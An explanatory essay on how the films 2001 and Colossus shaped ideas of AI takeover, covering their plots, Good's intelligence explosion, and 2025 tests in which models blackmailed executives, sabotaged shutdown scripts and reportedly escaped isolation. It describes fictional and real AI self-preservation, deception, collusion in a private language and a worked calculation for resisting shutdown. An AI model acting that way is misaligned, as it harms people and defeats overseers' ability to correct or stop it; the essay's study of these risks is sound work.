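# How HAL 9000 and Colossus shaped public images of AI takeover

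## The two films and the Cold War world that produced them

HAL 9000 and Colossus are fictional computers that turn on the people who built them. HAL runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke. Colossus commands the American nuclear arsenal in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. In both films, people give a machine control of something their lives depend on, then cannot take it back when they want to.

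In an artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, an AI system gains lasting control over people against their will. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users wanted. Both films show misalignment, but only Colossus takes over. At the end of its film, it governs the world and nobody has a way to stop it. HAL controls one ship, and only until the last surviving astronaut disconnects it.

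### HAL 9000

The spaceship Discovery One is on its way to Jupiter. Two of its crew, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. HAL operates nearly everything on board. It speaks in a soft, even voice, beats Poole at chess and talks with both men as a colleague would.

The trouble starts when HAL reports that a control unit for the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman goes out in a pod, brings the unit back and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests reinstalling it and letting it fail to reveal the fault. Mission Control then reports that an identical 9000 computer on Earth disagrees with HAL's diagnosis. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

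Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk where HAL cannot hear. They test their privacy by ordering HAL to rotate the pod, and nothing happens. They agree to disconnect HAL if the antenna unit turns out to be working. But HAL can see them through the pod's window and reads their lips.

When Poole goes outside to replace the unit, HAL takes over his pod and attacks him with it, sending him tumbling into space with a severed air line. Bowman sets out in a second pod to recover him and leaves his helmet behind. While he is gone, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping men. Bowman returns with Poole's body and tells HAL to open the pod bay doors. HAL refuses, saying that it knows of the plan to disconnect it and that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardize. Bowman opens the emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms and fires the explosive bolts on the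 pod's door, and the rush of air carries him across the vacuum into the ship. He climbs into the room that holds HAL's memory and removes its modules one at a time. HAL pleads with him to stop as its mind fails, and finally sings "Daisy Bell". A recorded message then tells Bowman that the purpose of the voyage is to follow a radio signal that an alien object on the Moon sent to Jupiter.

Kubrick never settles why HAL kills. HAL says it is acting for the good of the mission, but it has already been wrong, or lied, about the antenna. A viewer can reasonably take the computer to be broken, afraid of disconnection, or loyal to orders that Bowman has not seen. Clarke's novel, published a few months after the film, attributes the killings to conflicting orders. Drawing on research in the Kubrick archive, Abrams (2017) describes in *What was HAL?* how Kubrick spent the last months of work on the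 film cutting its voiceover, most of its explanatory dialogue and a ten-minute prologue of interviews with scientists and theologians. Kubrick therefore created the ambiguity late and on purpose, not because his idea of the character was vague. A February 1966 draft, which Abrams attributes mostly to Kubrick alone, describes HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure".

### Colossus

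Charles Forbin, the chief designer of Colossus, switches the machine on in the opening scene. It sits deep in the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a barrier of radiation around it. It now controls the missiles of the United States and its allies, and nobody can take that control back. The President calls it the perfect defense system. The designers made its control permanent on purpose, since a computer that enemies cannot reach and whose decisions fear cannot affect should be a more dependable deterrent than a president.

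Colossus's first act is to display a warning that another system exists. It has worked out that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, which American intelligence had failed to identify. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree, partly because each hopes to learn what the other's machine can do. The computers begin with elementary multiplication and soon reach mathematics that no human can follow. They then settle on a language that neither side's scientists can read.

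The two leaders, afraid that their machines are trading secrets, cut the link. The computers demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at an oil field in western Siberia and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The leaders give in. Colossus intercepts the missile bound for Texas, but the other missile destroys the oil field and a nearby town. Washington tells the press that a test missile went astray and self-destructed, and Moscow blames a meteorite.

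The computers now give the orders. They decide that Guardian's designer, Kuprin, is redundant and threaten Moscow with a missile, so Soviet agents kill him. Colossus puts Forbin under surveillance day and night. Forbin persuades it that he needs privacy with a mistress, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so that she can carry messages to the rest of his team. Some programmers try to overload Colossus during a routine test, and it has them shot. Meanwhile, under a second plan, military crews start replacing the warheads' triggers with fakes, and Colossus appears not to notice.

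Colossus, now merged with Guardian, has noticed the sabotage. In a worldwide broadcast through a voice synthesizer, it calls itself the voice of "World Control" and offers humanity peace in return for obedience. As a lesson, it explodes two of the sabotaged missiles where they stand, killing thousands. It also plans a much larger computer complex on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave. Colossus tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion and that people will in time regard Colossus "not only with respect and awe, but with love". Forbin answers "Never!", and the film ends.

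Jones's novel follows the same course but takes place in the 1990s, in a "United States of North America". Forbin has doubts about the project before anyone switches the computer on, but the President dismisses them. One of Forbin's senior mathematicians is a Soviet spy. The new complex is to stand on the Isle of Wight, and Colossus answers the sabotage of the warheads by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, after which Forbin begs it to kill him. The largest difference is in the last words. Forbin makes the same vow in the book, but Jones ends by repeating the word as a question, "Never?" This leaves open whether Colossus is right about him, whereas the film ends with Forbin beaten and defiant. The novel's ending is bleaker because a population that loved its ruler would have stopped looking for a way out.

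### Computers and the bomb

Stories about machines displacing people were old by the 1960s. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, traces them back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* and finds them commonplace by the 1930s. The first electronic computers, built during and after the Second World War, filled rooms, and writers went from imagining metal men to imagining single giant brains that ran whole societies.

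Some of those giant computers were already in military use. From the late 1950s the United States ran SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of IBM-built computers that gathered radar reports, tracked aircraft approaching North America and helped operators to direct fighters towards them. People still made the decisions in SAGE, whereas Jones's premise is a fully automatic system. Missiles cut the time for a decision to minutes, which gave strategists a reason to want automation and everyone else a reason to fear it.

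The most direct forerunner on screen is Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe* (1964), based on a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler. An electrical fault in a computer sends a group of American bombers an apparently genuine order to attack Moscow. Soviet jamming blocks the radio, and the crews have been told to distrust any recall in case it is a Soviet trick. The President cannot stop the last plane. He orders an American pilot to drop a nuclear weapon on New York to persuade the Soviet leader that the attack is an accident and so prevent a general war. The Defense Department and the Air Force refused to help with the production, and the credits end with a statement that both said their safeguards made such an event impossible.

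Kubrick had made his own version of this story. *Dr. Strangelove*, released nine months before *Fail Safe*, ends with a Soviet doomsday weapon that responds automatically to an attack and destroys civilization. Kubrick sued over the similarity between the two films, and Columbia Pictures settled the matter by distributing both and releasing Kubrick's first. His next film was *2001*, so he turned to HAL just after making a film about a machine that nobody could call off.

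The machines in *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* have no goals of their own. A machine breaks in *Fail Safe*, while the one in *Dr. Strangelove* works as its builders intended, and people die because no one can intervene in time. In *Colossus*, Jones kept the irrevocable control but gave it to a machine with a mind. Franklin describes a series of such catastrophes in 1960s fiction, and prefers Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" to *Colossus*. In Ellison's story, the American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge into one being, which kills everyone except five people whom it keeps to torture. The worry also appeared outside fiction, as when Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told the business readers of *Fortune* that the electronic computer was reviving the ancient fear that human inventions would overwhelm their makers.

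By 1970, audiences could connect the fear to more real events. The University of Southern California's online essay *Colossus* places the film a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and interprets it as expressing anxiety about networked "electronic brains". This may describe how audiences took the film, but it cannot explain the plot, because Jones's novel had already linked the two computers in 1966, three years before the ARPANET connection. The essay also compares the film's logic of automation and control with the logic that kept the American war in Vietnam going. It questions whether either superpower would hand over its missiles for good, but this premise is no harder to accept than the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. Both films involve a deterrent that nobody can cancel, which makes it both effective and frightening.

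### What researchers gave to the screen

HAL and Colossus also owe something to working computer scientists and their employers, though how much is a matter of dispute in HAL's case.

IBM's part is the best documented. On 22 September 1965 Kubrick wrote to his associate Roger Caras that the production badly needed "a mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon, and asked whether IBM could lend one. The British Film Institute prints the memo in *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*. IBM offered designs for the ship's computer, then called Athena, but Kubrick turned them down as too complex. According to a letter that Abrams quotes, he wanted a computer room with equipment "that can be used in action sequences". He was asking for help with the set and the vocabulary, not for a theory of how a computer might go wrong.

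That part of the story came from the writers, and it made the partnership awkward. On 31 August 1966 Kubrick asked Caras whether IBM knew that a main theme of the film was "a psychotic computer", and said he did not want the company to feel swindled. Caras replied that he had told IBM's head of public relations everything, including the deaths, and that the company had no objection so long as nobody linked its name to the equipment failure. Abrams adds that IBM later insisted that its logos be removed from Discovery's instrument panels and advised its staff not to see the film.

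After the film's release, viewers noticed that each letter of "HAL" comes one place before the matching letter of "IBM". Kubrick and Clarke denied that this was intentional and said the name stood for "heuristically programmed algorithmic" computer. Abrams suspects their denial was misdirection, citing a calculation that puts the odds against coincidence at 8,788 to 1, but accepts that nobody will ever know. The calculation proves little because it treats the name as three letters drawn at random, when the writers obviously wanted it to sound like a man's name, and because it counts only the one coincidence that people happened to spot.

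*Colossus* also had corporate help. By the usual account, Control Data Corporation, a rival of IBM, lent the production $4.8 million worth of real computers for free and had its name displayed prominently on each one.

Reference works name Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as HAL's adviser more often than any other scientist. Many call him the film's main adviser on AI and describe HAL's abilities as the considered forecast of respected scientists. There is some support for this view. The mid-1960s were an optimistic time, when Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work that a man can do. The journalist Simson Garfinkel wrote in *Wired* in 1997 that Kubrick and Clarke tried to make HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could be by 2001.

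Minsky's own recollection is much more modest. In a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he says that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, which the production did not use because artists drew the ship's displays by hand. Kubrick was also curious about AI and invited Minsky to the studio, but "didn't tell me anything about the story exactly". The main question Minsky remembered was whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He answered that their voices would be good, but he doubted they would understand what they were saying. HAL does understand what it says, so if Minsky's memory was right more than forty years later, Kubrick heard his adviser's forecast and went beyond it on the central point.

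There is less evidence about the other scientist, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry in the online timeline History of Information, states that Kubrick consulted Good about computing and AI but does not describe what Good told him. The IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, is detailed enough to list a consultancy of a few weeks at IBM, but its only mention of *2001* is that Clarke used Good's name. In the novel, the narrator explains that Minsky and Good had shown in the 1980s how neural networks could grow themselves under any learning program. The novel thus credits two living researchers with work behind HAL's brain that they had not done. Good later remarked that Clarke should have said the 1990s.

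Good had published an argument about dangerous machines before either film existed. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defines it as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote this conclusion tend to drop Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us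 how to keep it under control", which shows that Good did not assume people would work out how to control it themselves.

Good had already said in a 1959 lecture at IBM that the intelligence explosion might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning in which Turing imagines people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and feeling humbled even so. The idea of shutting down the machine, which Bowman does as a last resort and Colossus's designers gave up the power to do, was thus in the research literature, or close to it, well over a decade before audiences saw either film.

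HAL falls short of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine because it never designs a successor and one resourceful man outwits it. Colossus comes much closer. It produces science beyond human knowledge, detects every plot against it and orders the construction of a computer greater than itself. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved", and Colossus's last prophecy to Forbin is nearly the same. Jones's novel appeared a year after Good's paper, but the resemblance may well be coincidental, because these ideas were circulating at the time.

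The origin of the fictional computer's name is also unclear. Good had helped design and use a wartime code-breaking computer called Colossus, and the University of Southern California essay presumes that the fictional one honours it. But the British government kept that machine secret until the 1970s, after the novel and the film had come out, so Jones would have needed inside knowledge to intend the tribute.

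HAL's dying song is the best example, though a small one, of an idea that undoubtedly passed from a laboratory to the screen. In the early 1960s Clarke heard John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, demonstrate speech synthesis by having an IBM computer sing "Daisy Bell", and he remembered it. The writers drew on fiction at least as freely. In their earliest draft the computer was a robot called Socrates, whose designer orders it, as a demonstration, to cut off the oxygen to two hibernating men. Socrates refuses, citing the rule against harming humans from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. In the finished film, HAL turns off the hibernating crew members' life support without being ordered to.

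Good thought ideas could also pass from science fiction to science. Right after the sentence about docility, he writes that it is curious how seldom people make this point outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the passage.

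## The case that HAL and Colossus show a real danger

People who take HAL and Colossus seriously as warnings usually argue that the machines bear their victims no malice and kill because killing helps them do something people told them to do. If so, engineers cannot remove the danger by leaving anger or ambition out of the design.

This argument depends on why the machines kill. Colossus's reasons are clear in its film, but Kubrick and Clarke gave several conflicting explanations for why HAL kills.

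### Why HAL kills

*2001 A Space Odyssey* (1965), a screenplay draft with pages dated December of that year, contains an explanation of HAL's malfunction that was later dropped. After Bowman disconnects HAL, Mission Control calls him, and an expert named Simonson tells him what probably went wrong. Two months earlier, Poole had asked HAL whether the voyage was only a routine continuation of the space program, and HAL had falsely answered that it was. HAL's programmers had made it truthful about everything except this subject, on which it had orders to lie for security reasons.

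Simonson believes the contradiction gave HAL "neurotic symptoms". They centred on the radio link with Earth, perhaps because HAL blamed Earth for its situation, which would explain the false alarm about the antenna. When HAL was finally threatened with disconnection, it acted to protect itself, because it had never been unconscious and disconnection must have seemed like death. Simonson admits that all this is very speculative.

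Clarke's novel keeps most of this account but tells it from inside HAL's mind. The philosopher Dennett (2020) quotes the main passages in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s. HAL is aware only of "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth", and begins to make mistakes. When the crew threaten to disconnect it, HAL resolves to remove the source of its frustrations, without rancor or pity. It will then continue the mission alone, following orders it already holds for the ultimate emergency. Under those orders, HAL could lose the whole crew and still count the mission as a success.

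The neatest explanation comes from Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designer, Chandra, restarts the computer and finds that its basic purpose, to process information without distortion or concealment, had clashed with an order to keep the discovery on the Moon secret. With the crew dead, HAL could satisfy both. People often repeat this as the meaning of *2001*, but nobody states it in the 1968 film. Simonson's speech in the draft describes a disturbed machine defending itself, but doesn't say that killing the crew would resolve the conflict.

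Kubrick gave the critic Joseph Gelmis a different explanation in interviews and letters from 1968 and 1969. In *The Film Director as Superstar*, he said HAL went through an "acute emotional crisis" because it could not face evidence that it made mistakes, and he did not mention secrecy or orders. He also said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine that was smarter than people and could learn from experience would develop fear, love, hate and envy, and so could have a nervous breakdown.

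This account gives the least support to the claim that a machine can be dangerous without feelings, but part of it holds even if the machine has none. Dennett considers HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story, because a heuristic program takes shortcuts that usually work and must therefore sometimes be wrong. He quotes Alan Turing's remark in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. A computer that assumes it is infallible will attribute every discrepancy to human error, as HAL does, and will regard a decision to switch it off as another such error.

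HAL's behaviour in the film fits all of these accounts, so anyone who cites HAL as a case of conflicting orders is relying on Clarke's books and on a scene that isn't in the film.

### The conflicting orders, step by step

The conflicting orders still make a good worked example. HAL must report accurately to the crew, conceal the purpose of the mission from them, and complete the mission. Each order is reasonable taken alone. As long as nobody asks about the purpose, HAL can obey all of them by saying nothing, but Poole's question makes silence impossible. HAL then has these options:

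| What HAL could do | Report accurately | Keep the secret | Complete the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the crew the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Go on lying to them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let them disconnect it | No, it stops reporting | Yes | Doubtful |
| Kill them and fly on alone | Yes, nobody is left to mislead | Yes, nobody is left to find out | Yes |

Killing the crew is the only option that satisfies all of HAL's orders, though none of them mentions killing. Greenbaum (2026), in *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026*, contrasts HAL with Ash, the android in *Alien*, who has explicit instructions to sacrifice its crew if necessary. HAL has no such instructions. The table has no column for keeping the crew alive, a requirement that a human officer would not need to see in writing.

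Adding that column would rule out the killings, but every other option would still break at least one order. HAL would also need permission to fail at something, or to tell Mission Control that it could not follow all its orders.

The example doesn't fully explain the plot. In the draft, the mission commander, Kaminsky, was going to tell Bowman and Poole everything once he woke up, so HAL only had to wait. Kaminsky presumably knew the secret already, so killing him in his sleep did nothing to protect it. The conflict can explain the strain on HAL, but not the timing of the murders or the choice of victims. The plan to disconnect HAL explains both. Once Bowman and Poole were ready to switch it off, HAL could no longer wait, and any sleeper who woke might have helped them.

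### Why almost any goal makes shutdown a threat

An instrumental goal is something sought only because it helps with another goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this idea to self-preservation. An AI agent that stops running can no longer work on its task, so staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, and nobody has to program in a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to gaining control over its surroundings, including the people in them, and to learning more about those surroundings. The paper adds that some people might also deliberately give an AI system a drive to preserve itself, including well-meaning people who want it to seem more human.

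Suppose an AI system assigns 100 points to its task being finished and no value to anything else. It estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 40% chance if someone switches it off and others take over. Shutdown would lower its expected score by 50 points, so it will resist if resisting would lower the score by less than that. If its makers never included a penalty for hurting people, harm to people won't count against resisting.

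A system can calculate that it should resist being switched off without feeling any fear. A heavy penalty for harm or disobedience would change that result, and so would doubt about the task itself, because a system that is unsure what people want can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misunderstood them. HAL draws the opposite conclusion when it refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

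*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to AI safety, uses HAL as a case study and identifies self-preservation as one of HAL's instrumental goals. The guide scores HAL twice. With hindsight, it gives HAL a 2 for "escape potential", because HAL breaks protocol to avoid disconnection. Based on what people knew before the accident, it gives HAL a 0, because engineers had called HAL perfectly safe. The second score is more worrying, because people relied on that assessment when they gave HAL control of the life support.

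Dennett reaches a related conclusion through criminal law. A guilty mind, in the legal sense, requires purposes and beliefs but not emotions, and he thinks that many computer programs at the time he wrote already had simple versions of both. In HAL's defense, he would argue that Bowman's act was closer to assault than to murder, because someone could have put the memory modules back. HAL may not have understood that the disconnection was reversible. And if HAL believed the mission would fail without it, it was like a person who has devoted their life to one cause. Dennett means this as a partial excuse, but it is bad news for anyone designing such a machine, because HAL's reasons would then be ones that a sane and unemotional agent could share.

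### Colossus and the goal of peace

Colossus's makers gave it one purpose, preventing war, and no conflicting orders, and it succeeds. Pynadath (2007), an AI researcher, writes in the humorous series *Evil AI @ The Movies* that Colossus solves its task by joining its Soviet counterpart to enslave, and thereby unite, the people of the world.

The joke is also a fair account of the logic. A computer that only deters attacks can fail if a government miscalculates, so ruling the governments is a surer way to prevent war. Scott makes the same argument in the science-fiction magazine *Strange Horizons*, writing that Colossus must control humanity to secure peace because humans start wars. Killing thousands of people does not conflict with its purpose, which is to prevent war and does not include protecting lives or freedom. By this measure, even the plan to fit the warheads with fake triggers threatens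 peace, because warheads that cannot explode are no deterrent.

A badly chosen goal is less dangerous when someone can correct it. Pynadath points out that HAL, which came from a space exploration program, had a mechanism that let an astronaut deactivate its higher functions, while Colossus, which came from a defense program, had none. The barrier that keeps Soviet saboteurs out of Colossus also keeps out American engineers who change their minds about it. Pynadath adds that a machine controlling the whole nuclear arsenal hardly needs superior intelligence, since a single rule to launch a missile at anyone who refuses a demand could have achieved the same success. On this view, much of the danger comes from what people connected to the computer, however intelligent it was.

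Colossus's alliance with Guardian removes the last check on the two computers. Until they cooperate, each faces a rival arsenal that it does not control. Afterwards, even a government that found a way to destroy its own machine would not escape, because it would be disarmed while the other machine still had its weapons. The computers also communicate in a private language, so the scientists cannot find out what they have agreed.

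Pynadath calls the discovery of Guardian the key strategic move, and notes that Colossus and Guardian cooperate easily even though one is centralized and the other decentralized. They can because their goals are compatible. The two governments were enemies and assumed their machines would be too. Anyone who hopes to use one AI system to restrain another has to make sure that they wouldn't both gain by escaping restraint.

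### Who draws which lesson

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, takes a narrow lesson from HAL. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that the central lesson of *2001* was "you should not make AI lie". In his account, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith without telling them what it was, and "concluded that it therefore had to take them there dead". Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview* records him making much the same point earlier.

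Musk fairly credits the lesson to Clarke, since it is essentially the explanation in *2010*. He then applies it to "politically correct" AI, which he thinks might go insane from having to say things it does not believe. The story gives less support to this, because HAL's trouble comes from hiding a particular fact from people whose lives depend on it. Patel raised the broader difficulty that developers train models by rewarding them for passing checks, and a model can learn to pass by fooling the checker, although nobody ordered it to lie. A ban on forced lying would not have stopped Colossus either, because its makers never asked it to lie.

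Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, also says he would not ask an improved HAL to keep secrets or tell lies. But in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun: Was HAL 9000 Good or Evil?*, he focuses more on what HAL's makers left out. He calls HAL an example of "value misalignment," in which a machine with an objective and no rule against killing people will do damaging things to reach it. He compares the remedy to laws, which have long limited what people may do in pursuit of their own aims. At the time, he thought the question too abstract to be worth much effort because autonomous intelligent machines did not exist. That objection is much weaker now that companies set AI agents to work on long tasks with little supervision.

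*Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026), an article on the entertainment site Den of Geek, argues that HAL is a more useful warning than Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, because HAL does not simply decide that humans are the enemy. The two stories are more alike than the article suggests. In the version of Skynet's story that Rojas retells, the network attacks when frightened people try to shut it down, and HAL's killings also follow a plan to disconnect it. HAL is still the better teaching example, because Clarke's account lets a reader trace the trouble back to instructions that people wrote.

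Rojas also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that a catastrophe requires no evil intentions, only a highly capable machine and "humans who have an imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly". This fits Colossus better than HAL, because Forbin's team specified peace and left out everything else that people value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise bases its argument about shutdown on the nature of goals. Neither argument depends on the films, so both are better evidence of a real danger than any reading of a screenplay.

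### Tests on real AI systems

Until recently nobody could check such reasoning against the behaviour of a working system. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a safety report that included tests of this behaviour. According to the report, quoted in Fortune (2025), the model generally tried to preserve itself by ethical means. When no ethical means were available, it sometimes tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

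A month later Anthropic published results for sixteen models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that controlled an email account at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. Alex could learn from the emails that the company was turning to a global strategy, that an executive planned to shut Alex down later that day, and that the executive was having an affair. Alex therefore faced both a conflict over goals and an approaching shutdown, as HAL does in Clarke's account.

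Fortune (2025) reported in June that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive 96% of the time in an experiment. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, the models could cause the executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert, which closely resembles HAL's killing of the sleeping crew.

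Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler test in 2025, and journalists soon compared the result to HAL. Its researchers gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The result fits the argument about instrumental goals, since o3 had been given no reason to avoid shutdown except the unfinished problems. It also fits a more mundane explanation, that training had rewarded o3 for getting around obstacles and it treated the script as another one.

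Many readers objected that the blackmail scenarios were contrived, and they were right. The experimenters put evidence of the affair in the inbox, set the deadline and ruled out the ethical alternatives. The 96% figure is how often Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail when the experimenters had made it the obvious move, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how often an office assistant will threaten a manager. A model might also have treated the scenario as a story and played its part.

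Futurism concedes that the set-up probably does not reflect real use, but replies that safety testing exists to plan for the worst case. That is reasonable, because the experiment tested what a model does in such a situation, however rarely it arises. Developers had trained these models to avoid harming people, but the training usually failed here. Unusual situations will also arise more often as companies give more agents access to real email accounts.

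Newer models do better on the same test. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described blackmail of this kind as close to absent. It also noted that the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

The models of 2025 had far less control than the computers in the films. HAL ran the air supply and Colossus ran the missiles, while the models had only an imaginary inbox or a short script, and the researchers could end any trial at any time. None of the models came near an AI takeover, and as Greenbaum observes, none had killed anyone. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* notes that HAL never hacks into systems it was not designed to control. In this respect, OpenAI models went further than HAL in July 2026, when, as Rojas recounts, they escaped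 the isolation their testers had imposed and gained access to other organisations' systems.

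## The case that the films mislead people about AI risk

When a real incident resembles a scene in *2001*, critics distrust the impression that the film predicted it. They object that stories are not evidence, that fictional computers are metaphors, that films give machines human feelings, and that tales of AI takeover suit the companies selling AI. Some of these critics think the danger is real and that the films make it harder to explain.

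### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, uses the phrase "generalizing from fictional evidence" for the error of treating invented events as evidence of what is likely. He found that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by naming a film or Isaac Asimov's robots.

Yudkowsky argues that storytellers have to hold an audience, and some outcomes make poor films however likely they are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. A careful viewer could try to correct for this bias, but stories also leave out uncertainty. A forecaster can say that a computer in HAL's position would probably obey but might stall or kill, whereas Kubrick had to choose one outcome to film.

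Every detail a writer adds makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a plot has ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it. The full plot has only about an 11% chance of happening, even though no single detail sounds far-fetched. Once people call the whole scenario "HAL", they stop noticing how many separate assumptions it contains.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the damage happens earlier, when people choose which possibility to discuss. Picking out one future from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones takes 100 bits of evidence, because each bit halves the number left. The first 98 bits narrow the possibilities to four, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the few candidates worth considering. People who begin by asking whether AI will behave like HAL are relying on a screenwriter, rather than evidence, to choose the candidate.

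Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. The question confined him to two answers, even though the journalists didn't believe either film was a prophecy. It also led people to ask whether humans or machines would win, rather than how many kinds of mind an AI system might have or how much depends on the way people build the first systems. Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional person.

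Yudkowsky himself believes that AI takeover could kill everyone. His objection to judging the risk by films also applies to people who dismiss it because it sounds like a film.

The best reply is that a story can illustrate an argument that doesn't depend on it. One way to check is to ask whether the argument has any support outside the film. The argument that shutdown threatens almost any goal passes this test, because it needs only a goal and some probabilities. The claim that a computer in charge of nuclear weapons would detect every plot against it fails, because its only support is that Colossus did so in the film. Even a fair illustration can mislead, however, because a vivid example tends to make a danger seem more probable as well as easier to understand.

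### Machines as metaphors

Isabella Hermann's *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), a one-page comment in a scientific journal, interprets *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot woman who escapes her maker, as a story of suppression and deception. Her longer paper, *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), extends the argument to science fiction generally. Scholars often study such films as "AI narratives", the stories through which a society understands AI. Hermann thinks this makes it too easy to mistake the films for forecasts. Writers begin with a human drama and give the machine whatever powers the drama requires, such as a will of its own when the film needs a villain, regardless of what real computers can do.

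On this view, HAL can stand for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame "human error" for what may be signs of a deeper fault. Hermann groups Colossus with Skynet and other all-powerful systems that represent an individual's helplessness under dictatorship.

Hermann argues that literal readings do harm because they hide the people who design, run and maintain AI systems. Audiences then worry about what machines intend, while governments and companies use AI to score, manipulate and watch people. Hermann is especially critical of educational films that borrow the same plots. One example is a 2017 short that the *Guardian* presented as raising questions about AI ethics. In it, a human actor plays a robot that becomes superintelligent while its makers discuss how to keep it from turning evil.

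A story can be both a metaphor and a forecast. In *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds*, Mehnert, Hermann and colleagues (2026) describe a continuum, proposed earlier by Hermann, from futures that a reader can treat as real possibilities to futures that expose present troubles. Kubrick put *2001* much nearer the first end. Teresa Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, quotes him as wanting to convey "the reality of a world populated" by machines at least as intelligent as people, "as ours soon will be". The studio's marketing promised that everything in the film could happen within three decades. Viewers who took HAL for a prediction were therefore not misreading the film, though the prediction could still be wrong.

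The complaint about hidden people doesn't fit *Colossus* well. The film's main character is the machine's designer, and the disaster follows from a decision that he and the President make openly. Hermann's 2021 list of real risks also predates today's AI agents.

### Malice, fear and the wish to survive

Emilia Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Javorsky recalls that every early article about the institute's AI work came with a picture of the Terminator. Javorsky says that people asked to imagine a powerful AI system think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", while real systems have "no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". Javorsky is objecting to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings or motives to things that may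 not have them.

A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, replies that critics have misremembered the films. In *The Terminator*, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat. In the sequel, it fights back when its frightened operators try to shut it down. Neither explanation involves hatred. skluug adds that HAL turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. According to skluug, the real worry requires only that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. skluug argues that telling the public the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describing machines that exterminate humanity, will only confuse them.

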